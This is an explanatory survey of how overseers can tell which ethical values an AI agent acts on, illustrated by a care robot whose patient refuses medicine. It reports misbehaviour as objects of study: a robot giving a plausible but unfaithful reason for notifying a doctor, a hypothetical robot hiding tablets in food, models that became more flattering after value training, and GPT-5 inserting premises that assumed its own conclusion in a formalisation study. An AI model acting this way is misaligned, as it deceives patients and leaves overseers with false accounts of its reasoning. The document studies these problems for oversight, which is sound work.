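# How Human Overseers Can Tell Which Ethical Values an AI Agent Acts On

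## What it means to make an agent's values visible to its overseers

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal without a person approving every step. Its actions often favour one good thing over another, such as a patient's freedom over their health. An overseer is a person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an agent. Researchers in machine ethics, AI alignment and interpretability study how overseers can find out which considerations affect an agent's choices. Early systems in machine ethics mostly followed rules written by their designers, so overseers could find this out fairly directly from the rules. Many current agents run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. These agents' behaviour comes largely from training, which doesn't leave a list of what they favour inside the model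 for an overseer to read.

### The patient who refuses medicine

A care robot reminds an elderly patient to take a tablet, and she refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, remind her again later, or notify the doctor. Accepting respects her freedom to decide, while notifying the doctor protects her wellbeing but overrides her wishes. Reminding her later is a gentler way to protect her wellbeing, though enough reminders amount to pressure. If she learns that the robot reports her, she may also trust it less and stop being candid with it. The robot faces a value conflict, which means that serving one value requires giving up some of another.

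The case has a long history in machine ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a version of it in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* and credit it to Anderson and colleagues, who drew on work by Buchanan and Brock. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, recounts how Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson gave a humanoid robot a principle for making this choice. Products are now close to this case. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot that tracks a user's medications and can notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell.

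People who agree on which values matter in elder care still rank them differently from one situation to the next. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every group of stakeholders put autonomy above care when a resident turns down a therapy session that the robot has announced. A relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". But in one answer, safety came first if staff might be unable to find the resident afterwards.

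### Three working definitions of a value

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a designer can equate a value with a reward function, so that the agent values whatever earns reward. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximizes the expected sum of these numbers.

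Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a single reward number allows for only one respect in which an act can be good. A run is good for your health and bad for your comfort, but a total doesn't show both. Suppose notifying the doctor earns 3 and accepting the refusal earns 2. The 3 might be 5 for health minus 2 for lost freedom, or 3 for following clinic procedure and nothing for health. The only justification such an agent can give for its choice is that it maximized the reward.

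A designer can instead keep the components separate. Under this second definition, a value is a named term in a principle for comparing actions, with a weight that sets how much it counts. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot scores autonomy at 1 when it obeys the patient, 0.5 when it only records a missed dose and −0.7 when it reports her. Each further reminder lowers the autonomy score by another 0.1. The robot scores wellbeing separately, and adjustable settings fix how much of either it may sacrifice. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) formalises a care agent that works in a related way, with duties in place of utilities. An overseer can read such values off the design, provided the designers thought of everything that would matter.

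Overseers can apply the third definition without access to the robot's design. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for steering what language models express, uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as priorities that hold across situations and guide trade-offs when norms or incentives conflict. By this definition, whatever the robot's code contains, freedom is one of its values if it gives way to patients over tablets, meals and bedtimes.

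Methods for measuring human values need some adaptation for AI models. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) point out that surveys of human values assume a respondent with coherent preferences about the world, and ask, for example, whether the respondent enjoys life's pleasures. Arora and colleagues count any behavioural trait that can show in a model's text, such as honesty or curiosity, as an AI value. This definition makes values easier to measure, but it covers a model's manner of speaking as well as the priorities it acts on.

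For an overseer, the most useful definition of "value" is close to the third: a consideration about what is good or right that an agent gives weight to across many situations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that language models possess an intrinsic, measurable value system, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) grants them only acquired preferences, because natural selection never shaped them to survive and reproduce. The disagreement is largely about where a priority must come from to count as a value. An overseer can leave that question open, because an acquired preference that regularly leads an agent to send messages to doctors affects patients just as an inherent value would.

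### Values that nobody wrote down

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. In preference training, developers adjust it towards the answers that people or other models prefer, often with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. These preferences seem to determine the model's values only partly.

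*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on a version of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored single-word replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On that prompt, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, with a medium-sized effect. The same split already appears in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. Ranking words is very different from deciding about a tablet, so these results do not predict what a care robot would do. They do show a leaning that no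 one specified and that training on identical preference data did not remove.

*Value Drifts* (2025) points to a somewhat later stage. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning largely set models' stances on contested topics such as abortion, and three methods of preference training on two popular datasets then barely changed them. The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, and both found that preference training had less effect than its purpose would suggest.

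Training a model towards one value can change its behaviour in other ways. Arora and colleagues trained eight open models towards one of fifteen values at a time. The models also expressed related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. All fifteen values made the models' language more human-like, and more validating and flattering towards the user. A clinic that ordered an empathetic robot might therefore get one that gives in to patients' refusals in order to please them.

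### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions and turns its text into actions. Together, the model and harness make up the agent. A care robot's harness might include a clock, a camera that checks whether the pill has left its box, a way to contact the doctor and written instructions from the clinic.

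A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's observations, tool calls and actions in one task. Here it would include the reminder, the refusal, the check for earlier missed doses and the message, if the robot sends one.

Chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. It began as a prompting technique in which users gave the model examples of such reasoning to follow, but many models now produce it without being asked. Because it reads like deliberation, people easily take it for a record of why the agent acted.

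An agent's harness can determine an ethical outcome regardless of the agent's values. A robot that has no way to contact the doctor will accept every refusal by a patient, and its record will look as if it valued the patient's freedom. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) follows James Moor in saying that an agent fulfils an expectation implicitly when it lacks the ability to violate it. Overseers should therefore check that an agent could have acted differently before they attribute a choice to its values.

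### Stated values and revealed values

The robot's stated values are the ones it gives if asked what matters most when a patient refuses. Its revealed values are the ones an observer infers from what it chooses or does. The two can differ without any intent to deceive, since a model may have learned how care workers talk about autonomy and separately learned a habit of calling the doctor.

A single action is weak evidence of an agent's values, because agents with different values can act the same way. Ramanayake and Nallur gave four simulated robots different settings, from strong concern for autonomy to strong concern for wellbeing, and ran each through six cases that varied the importance of the medicine and the number of missed doses. In three of the six, including both cases with insulin, all four robots alerted the care-worker at the same point. With a painkiller and no earlier missed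 doses, they acted differently. One kept giving reminders, two eventually just recorded the missed dose, and the one tuned for wellbeing alerted the care-worker.

The robots agreed because they are designed to consult their value settings only when their built-in rules conflict with the stored opinion of a care expert, and there was no conflict over insulin. An overseer who concluded from the insulin alert that a robot prioritized wellbeing would have been wrong about the one tuned most strongly for autonomy.

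### Explanation and justification

"Why did you call the doctor?" can be a request for the cause of the call or for a defence of it. An explanation, in the sense that matters to an overseer, describes what caused the choice. A justification describes what would make the choice right. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process.

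Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a government may introduce it because ministers would profit from their stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The entry also distinguishes reasons that only explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but she is innocent and nothing justifies it. Similarly, if a robot calls the doctor because its camera missed the patient swallowing the tablet, that error explains the call but does not justify it.

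Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish the verdict on an action as a whole from the considerations that contribute to it. If you break a dinner promise to save a drowning child, you do the right thing, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you feel you owe your friend an apology. If a record states only that the robot notified the doctor "for the patient's wellbeing", an overseer can't tell whether the robot gave any weight to her freedom. The overseer needs to know that to predict what the robot will do when the two values are more evenly balanced.

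### Plausible and faithful accounts

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives two criteria for judging such accounts. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision, and it can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

Suppose the patient refuses a blood-pressure tablet at half past nine in the evening and the robot messages the doctor. When she objects, it replies that a missed dose could harm her and that her health came first. Both she and the doctor find this convincing. But in training the robot's model picked up a tendency to close every open task before the night shift, and messaging the doctor closes this one. The reply is therefore plausible but unfaithful. It may even justify the message, since perhaps the doctor ought to know, but the doctor can't rely on it to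 predict what the robot will do. The robot will message again if she refuses a vitamin at the same hour, yet if she refuses insulin in the morning, it will tell nobody until evening.

Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one, so people's approval measures plausibility. Because an explanation simplifies, it will misdescribe the model's process on some inputs. They therefore ask how faithful a method is for a given model and range of cases, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful.

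Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are harsher. They write that a machine with a good enough "rationalisation engine" could give ethical reasons for nearly everything it does without describing what caused any of it, and they conclude that such reasons are no guide at all. That is true if an overseer takes the reasons on trust, but an overseer can also check what the robot's reply implies by using an altered case, a copy of the situation with one or a few features changed. For example, the overseer could keep the same tablet but move the refusal to the morning. If the robot no longer messages the doctor, the hour affected its decision and its reply left that out.

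### Minimum levels of interpretability

How much an overseer needs to see may depend on the agent. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, made this into a proposal for programs that make moral decisions with some autonomy. They order the options by how hard they are to build:

- a black box, whose reasoning nobody can inspect;
- post-hoc explanation, in which a secondary model accounts for the black box's outputs;
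- algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the agent learns, which they would express as logical rules or probabilistic limits on its behaviour;
- decomposability, an intuitive step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

The more an agent can do and the more people it can affect, the higher the minimum standard for making its values visible. They ask for guarantees on how a single-purpose agent behaves. For example, a robot that only gives reminders might come with a proven limit on how often it repeats them. A general-purpose agent should also explain its steps as it works. Even a black box that people trust within a narrow task should give consistent explanations, or make consistent decisions, across the important subgroups of people it serves. They advise against agents that learn their morality entirely from the environment and prefer agents that start from stated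 principles, whether or not the agents also learn.

They do not think tests of inputs and outputs can replace all this, because a machine that had memorised enough acceptable answers would pass and might still give unacceptable answers in other cases.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe the evidence behind their levels as limited. A more serious problem is that the levels rank kinds of account by how hard they are to build, which doesn't show whether a given account is true. They discuss chain of thought as a way to make large models decomposable, but a chain of thought can be as unfaithful as the robot's reply about blood pressure. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. A minimum level can require an agent to give reasons, but the overseer still has to find out whether the agent acted on them.

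### The overseer's three questions

When the robot's message reaches the doctor, its overseer can ask which values decided this case, what the robot will do in the next one, and whether the reason it gave was the one it acted on. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Knowing that the robot always reports missed insulin helps an overseer predict its behavior but doesn't reveal its values, as the four simulated robots show. An accurate explanation of one evening's decision may be a poor guide to what the robot will do for a patient whose case depends on other considerations.

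Several kinds of evidence can help answer these questions. Agents with ethical principles written into them can compute explanations from those principles. Observers can infer values from an agent's choices, set up situations where values conflict, or run behavioural audits, which are planned tests that score what an agent does against a list of values or rules. Records of deployed systems show what happens outside tests, and a log can include a value trace, which lists the options considered for each decision and the values that counted for and against them. Researchers can compare an agent's self-explanations, its own accounts of why it chose as it did, with its actual choices and with its decisions in altered cases. Studies of human readers show what people understand from these accounts, and researchers can take measurements inside the model to look for the decision process itself.

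## Explanations derived from ethical principles written into the agent

Before language models could act as agents, researchers in machine ethics built agents that explain their choices using written principles. Newer systems reuse parts of these designs, often adding a language model.

### A principle learned from ethicists' judgements

Liao and colleagues formalised a care agent from the Andersons' work on what they call value-driven agents. The agent can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about a medicine, engage a patient who has been still too long, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its waiting position ("seek task"). It compares these actions on seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do her good, keep up interaction with her, respect her autonomy and prevent long immobility.

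The robot first reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "reminded" and "refused medication". A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, then uses these perceptions to score each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction. The scores below are for a fully charged robot whose patient has been reminded to take her medication and has refused. Every action scores zero on the duties concerning interaction and immobility.

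| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle that ranks the actions comes from ethicists' judgements on pairs of actions. The developers used only cases where the ethicists agreed on the duties involved, on how far each action met them and on which action was better. They then applied inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program starts with requirements so loose that any action counts as better than any other. It then raises selected requirements until the principle ranks every pair as the ethicists did.

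The resulting principle has ten clauses. For each duty, a clause sets a minimum for the first action's score minus the second's. The first action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

Seeking a task is the nearest this robot comes to accepting a refusal. Compared with seeking a task, warning scores 2 higher on avoiding harm and 1 higher on readiness, but 2 lower on doing good and 1 lower on autonomy. Warning ranks higher under a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 on avoiding harm and limits how much worse the action may be on commitments, doing good and immobility. The clause's minimum for autonomy is −4, the largest deficit the scale allows, so it sets no limit on how much worse the action may be for autonomy. An overseer can tell from the clause that this robot will override a patient's autonomy to any degree if doing so avoids more harm and stays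 within the other limits.

It's less clear why, because the program raises a minimum only when a case forces it to. The −4 may reflect a considered view that avoiding harm comes first, or it may mean that nobody gave the program a case in which a loss of autonomy outweighed harm. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented the link between the principle and its training cases, so their explanations can't show which is true.

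### From the ranking to an argument graph

The original agent could rank its actions but could not explain the ranking. Liao and colleagues recast its knowledge as a graph of arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument that its consequences are acceptable, so the robot should do it. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here, so they get no argument. If one of the remaining actions is preferable to another under a clause, the graph also has an argument that attacks the less preferable action. The premises of that argument are the clause and the better action's scores.

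Nothing attacks warning in this case, so the graph accepts it. The explanation is that warning's one point on avoiding harm overrides its one-point violations of doing good and autonomy. For a rejected action, the explanation is the attack that defeats it. For example, the robot didn't go and charge its battery because warning does more to avoid harm, and under the principle this outweighs the gain in readiness from charging. Both actions score −1 on doing good, so the explanation doesn't involve that duty.

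The graph was added to the agent later, so it might have given reasons for choices that the agent made in some other way. Liao and colleagues rule this out by proving that the graph can justify an action exactly when the agent's own ranking can put that action first.

Even so, an explanation can leave out a reason. Warning and notifying differ only in that warning does less damage to autonomy. Liao and colleagues derive the preference for warning from a clause that requires only that it be no worse on duties other than readiness. Another of the ten clauses, which requires an advantage of at least 1 on autonomy, would have given the same result from the same scores. An overseer should therefore look at the scores as well as the clause.

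The same method can explain what the robot takes to be true. In one example, its sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty. Under one rule, a full reading overrides a low one only if the battery is normal, so the robot rejects "fully charged" and the graph shows why. A care robot could handle conflicting evidence about whether a patient has swallowed a tablet in the same way, if someone had written the rule for it.

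### A planner with three definitions of permissible

A care robot often needs a sequence of actions, and one bad step can spoil an otherwise good plan. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, explain the ethics of whole plans. Their planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Designers describe the world as true-or-false facts, list the conditions and effects of each action, and give every fact and action a utility. A negative utility makes it morally bad. The planner can then apply one of three principles:

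- Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if it ends in a state worth at least as much as any other reachable state. A state's worth is the sum of the utilities of its facts.
- Do-no-harm permits a plan if its actions caused none of the bad facts that hold at the end.

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the trolley problem, in which a conductor can pull a lever to divert a train from five people towards one. The death of the five has utility −5 and their survival 5, while the death of the one has utility −1 and that person's survival 1. The actions of pulling the lever and refraining each have utility 0.

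| Plan | Worth of final state | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 5 − 1 = 4 | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Refrain | −5 + 1 = −4 | permissible | impermissible | permissible |

Refraining passes the do-no-harm test because the five are already going to die in the starting state, and refraining does not cause their deaths.

To explain a verdict, the program looks for the facts that determine it. Suppose a care robot plans to greet a patient, hide her tablet in yoghurt and tell her that the yoghurt is plain. The designers have scored greeting as good and the other two actions as bad. Deontology requires that no action in the plan be bad, so one bad action is enough to fail the plan. The program lists the badness of each action as a possible reason, then discards the badness of greeting because greeting is not bad. That leaves the badness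 of hiding the tablet and the badness of lying, each of which is a sufficient reason for the verdict.

The program then finds the smallest set that contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason, which here means both facts. Krarup and colleagues call the facts in this set the necessary reasons. They show the overseer that both steps have to be removed. An overseer told only about the lie might correct it and approve a plan that still hides the tablet.

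### How a question becomes a planning constraint

People often ask why an agent did one thing rather than another. For example, a planner working under do-no-harm might recommend refraining from pulling the lever. The conductor asks why it refrained rather than pulling the lever, and names do-no-harm as the principle to use. The program turns the question into a new planning problem, in which the plan must include pulling the lever and satisfy do-no-harm.

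The program changes the problem differently for each principle. For deontology, it deletes every bad action. For do-no-harm, it adds a marker to each bad fact to record whether an action has produced it, and forbids any final state in which the fact holds and the marker is set. For utilitarianism, it tries possible final states from best to worst until it finds one the planner can reach.

The planner finds no plan that pulls the lever and satisfies do-no-harm. The program then drops the principle and plans again, still requiring the lever to be pulled, to get a plan for comparison. It works out why each choice is permissible or impermissible and states the difference: refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, and pulling is impermissible because it causes the one. Krarup and colleagues also tested such explanations on readers, with encouraging results.

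### Rules fitted to a finished policy

Explanations of this kind need a principle that existed before the decision. Many agents have none, so researchers can only fit rules to their behaviour afterwards. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) did this for a simulated car trained by reinforcement learning to put pedestrians' safety above both its passengers' safety and reaching its destination. They turned records of its driving into about 4,000 examples and used inductive logic programming, as in the care agent, to search some 300 possible rules.

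Three rules covered about 70% of the examples. Under one of them, the car moves fast in a direction if the goal there is more than one cell away and the pedestrian is more than two cells away. Veronese and colleagues write that the rules reflect and explain what the agent learned, which was to protect pedestrians even when this meant moving more slowly.

They also built a second car that drives by the rules and ran both cars through 1,000 random scenarios. The rule-driven car hit pedestrians about as often as the original, 0.07 times per run against 0.077. It hit obstacles 0.33 times per run, while the original never hit one. Most of these obstacle collisions seem to have happened when no rule applied and the car fell back on a default slow move. But none of the three rules mentions obstacles, even though the original car protected its passengers by avoiding them. An overseer who relied on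 the rules would therefore miss one of the values the original car was trained to serve.

When rules are fitted to a policy afterwards, how well they match it has to be measured, and here the match is partial. The care agent doesn't need this measurement because it uses its principle to rank actions.

### When an explanation is faithful by construction

Some researchers call explanations "faithful by construction" when the system's design guarantees their faithfulness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, applies the phrase to ProoFVer, a program that judges claims. ProoFVer's verdict depends only on the proof it displays. *Moxia* (2026) describes a mathematical system with a similar guarantee. Its solvers record each step as they perform it, and a separate component puts the record into words. That component has no access to the problem, so it cannot add steps.

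The guarantee holds for an ethical explanation only if the principle it cites selected the action. The care agent meets this condition. Whether the planner of Krarup and colleagues meets it depends on what the user asks. When the planner works under do-no-harm and the explanation cites do-no-harm, that principle did exclude pulling the lever. But the conductor may ask again and pick utilitarianism. The program then replies that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one.

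Both statements are correct and may help the conductor decide what to do. In the example, the conductor decides to pull the lever. But utilitarianism had no influence on the planner's original choice. The utilitarian statement evaluates a plan, so it is a justification rather than an explanation. Anyone who mistook it for the planner's own reason would expect the planner to divert the next train, but under do-no-harm the planner would refrain again.

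An agent can also follow a principle that explains little of its choice. Deontology permits both trolley plans. If a deontological planner pulls the lever, the plan was permitted because the act of pulling a lever is harmless, but the planner chose it over the other plan for some other reason, perhaps the order of its search. A principle that only filters the options explains only why the agent ruled some of them out. The care agent's principle explains more of the choice because it ranks the options.

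An explanation's wording can also misstate the principle. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) reports that language models asked to explain an exact formula tend to paraphrase it, round its coefficients or leave out terms. It proposes having one model write the explanation and another reconstruct the formula from it, so that a program can compare the reconstruction with the original numerically. Explanations of a care robot's principle would need a similar check. "I warned her because her health comes first" omits the limits that the clause about harm sets on the other duties, even though it sounds like a fair summary.

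### Who supplies the numbers

Designers choose the utilities, so a faithful explanation may only repeat a designer's opinion. In the trolley model, pulling the lever has utility 0. If a designer had entered −1, deontology would have forbidden pulling it, and the program's explanation would have stated in equally certain terms that pulling a lever is inherently bad.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) objects to putting all outcomes on one scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

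*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, treats human control of the values as a strength. A human team decides which values to encode and what they mean, so the software does not become a moral agent and people stay responsible. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about responsibility. It also helps an overseer, who can dispute a −1 in a file more easily than a tendency hidden in a neural network, although the −1 may still be wrong.

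Kolker and colleagues keep different moral theories separate and let stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, choose and rank them. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, his risk of death is 60% each hour, or 84% over both. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is valued at −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has −5. Stealing is therefore better by expected value, though a duty not to steal would count against it.

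Their planner checks each possible outcome of a decision for objections that could be raised in hindsight, rather than converting the duty into points. An objection arises if the outcome violated a theory that another action's outcome would have respected, and if the chosen action also carried the greater risk of that violation. The planner prefers the action with the lowest probability of such an objection. The method still uses probabilities and utilities, but an overseer can trace each objection to a particular theory.

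Another approach is to let people correct the agent case by case. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall. At first the robot has no rule about drowning, so it continues its delivery when someone falls in. A moral judge, who might be a group of stakeholders, tells it that a person in the water was a reason for a rescue, and the robot adds this as a rule. Further feedback teaches it which obligation comes first when it can't rescue one person without pushing another off the bridge.

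Each rule was added in response to a particular correction, so a log of the corrections could connect the rules to cases, a link that the value-driven agent lacks. But Dargasz's judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments do not show whether people would give consistent feedback. In an earlier version of the idea, *Acting for the Right Reasons (2024)*, reasons filter out impermissible actions and reinforcement learning chooses among the rest. The reasons therefore explain why an action was ruled out, but not why the robot chose one permissible action over another.

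### The interpretation problem

*Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The paper argues that any rule has countless interpretations, some of which fit the rule's words but clash with what its writers wanted. It draws on Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A further rule to fix the meaning would itself need interpreting.

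One example comes from American football. Players once linked arms in a V around the ball carrier and charged down the field. This "flying wedge" broke no rule and worked very well, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the sport banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or artistry, and people may not have realised how much they valued them until the wedge appeared.

A care robot that has to minimise missed doses might likewise start hiding tablets in food. If it explained that it was minimising missed doses, the explanation would be faithful but would still mislead an overseer who understood the rule in its ordinary sense.

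Badea and Artus offer several partial remedies. Designers can build explicit values into the agent's reasoning and give them priority over practical goals. They can repeatedly correct the agent's behaviour to convey what they mean, and ask it to justify its choices. They can also use "relational" values, such as being trusted by a particular person, which that person can judge directly. Relying on relational values seems risky, because a person may trust a plausible explanation whether or not it is faithful. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable, since by their account the danger grows with a machine's causal power.

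The older designs offer a partial defence because people wrote the definitions their planners use. In the trolley model, "one will die" is a variable that pulling the lever switches on, and the planner cannot change its meaning. The planner may still find an unforeseen plan that meets every definition, as the football players did. But an overseer can check the definitions, for instance to see whether pressure on a patient counts as harm. The drawback is that the robot's information about its patient is limited to ten yes-or-no perceptions.

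### Language models joined to formal reasoners

Because a language model can process what a patient says, several recent systems use one to prepare input for a formal reasoner. In a common approach, the language model translates a problem into a formal language, and a solver works out the answer mechanically. *DeonticBench (2026)*, a benchmark for reasoning over rules, traces this approach to two systems from 2023, Faithful Chain-of-Thought and Logic-LM.

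The newer systems give the language model very different amounts of influence. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf, 2025) uses fixed rules to choose a system's response based on whether its uncertainty is low, medium or high. The rules also produce the plain-language rationale.

In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), the model proposes the ethical rules for planning problems that include elder care. The user edits the rules, ranks the ethical features in them from 1 to 5 and checks the code that the model writes from them. A classical planner then produces one plan with the rules and one without, so the user can see what difference the rules made. The model also gives its reasons for proposing each rule, but these are self-explanations that the planner does not verify. In an earlier evaluation of the method, code generation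 succeeded 82.2% of the time. Users need to be able to read planning code to check it, and Zhong and colleagues concede that most of the intended users probably can't.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system for recommending brain tumour treatments that also uses an argument graph. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds a tree of arguments for and against each treatment. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition under which it applies. For a particular patient, the program removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates how strong the case for each treatment is.

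The care robot's calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose "notify the doctor" starts with a score of 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.6 (the missed dose is dangerous) and one opposing argument of strength 0.5 (she understood what she was refusing). Support exceeds opposition by 0.1, so the score moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.55. If there is also a second opposing argument of strength 0.4 (she will stop confiding in the robot), the opposing arguments combine to 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Opposition now exceeds support by 0.1, so the score moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0 and ends at 0.45.

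Dejl and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful by construction. This is true of how the result follows from the tree, but not of why the language model produced 0.6, which the tree leaves out. A doctor who thinks 0.6 is too high can change it, and the change will carry over to every later case where the argument applies.

Translation into formal language is a more serious weakness. *SoK* warns of "silent mistranslation", in which a valid derivation answers a different question from the one asked. If the patient says "Not now, I'm still eating" and the model records "refused medication", the value-driven agent will validly derive that it should warn her, although she only asked to wait.

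Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such errors on 303 logic problems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. The models wrote their translations and proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. When a model did everything in one pass, the researchers found no systematic attempt to distort the translation to make a proof work. They then had the models translate first and prove afterwards, with the translation fixed. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, most often by assuming the conclusion it had to prove. Comparing the two stages exposed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added anything, but it mistranslated premises at the start, and the comparison didn't reveal this because its later steps were consistent with the mistake.

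Kim and colleagues also used another language model as a judge, which missed errors too. In one single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 changed a question about a design by Max into one about a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the change.

*Beyond LLM Judge (2026)*, on translating mathematics into Lean, recommends several checks because no single one is enough. A model inspects the translation directly, and the system translates the formal statement back into ordinary language to check whether the meaning has changed. The system also runs numerical tests and checks that a finished proof isn't trivially true. For the care robot, translating back would let a nurse compare "she refused her medication" with "Not now, I'm still eating" and see the difference at once. Numerical tests would help little because nobody has an independent measurement of autonomy or harm to compare with the robot's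 scores.

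## What an agent's choices can prove about its values

Many agents have no written principles for an overseer to read, but the overseer can still try to infer their values from their choices. Economists do this with shoppers. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from 1948, people choose what they prefer, so their purchases show their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to behaviour that takes many steps, by searching for reward functions that would explain the observed behaviour. Researchers developed it mainly so that machines could learn what people want, but the mathematics also works when a person is studying a machine.

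### Two refusals and a ratio

Suppose an overseer knows how the care robot scores its options on wellbeing and freedom, but not how much weight it gives to each. When the patient refuses a heart tablet, notifying the doctor scores +2 on wellbeing and −1 on freedom, while accepting the refusal scores zero on both. With weights w for wellbeing and f for freedom, notifying is worth 2w − f. If the robot notifies, 2w − f is above zero, so the robot gives freedom less than twice the weight of wellbeing. The choice doesn't narrow the weight further, because the robot would notify whether it gave freedom no weight at all or 1.9 times the weight of wellbeing.

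Next she refuses a painkiller. Notifying now scores +1 for wellbeing and −1 for freedom, and the robot accepts her refusal, so w − f is below zero and freedom weighs more than wellbeing. Together, the two choices put the ratio of freedom's weight to wellbeing's weight between 1 and 2.

Each refusal has its own threshold:

| Refused medicine | Wellbeing if robot notifies | Freedom if robot notifies | Robot notifies if f/w is below |
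|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | +2 | −1 | 2 |
| Antibiotic | +3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Painkiller | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Vitamin | +0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

A call about the antibiotic would take away more of her freedom because it would reveal an infection she wants to keep private. The antibiotic's threshold is in the middle of the remaining range of ratios, so testing it would cut that range in half. Testing the vitamin would add no information, since any robot with a ratio above 1 accepts that refusal too. No test of this kind can determine the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both would not change any of the robot's choices.

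### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) turned this reasoning into a general test, which they compare to a driver's test. The tester checks whether the robot acts well according to the human's values, without trying to find the robot's exact values.

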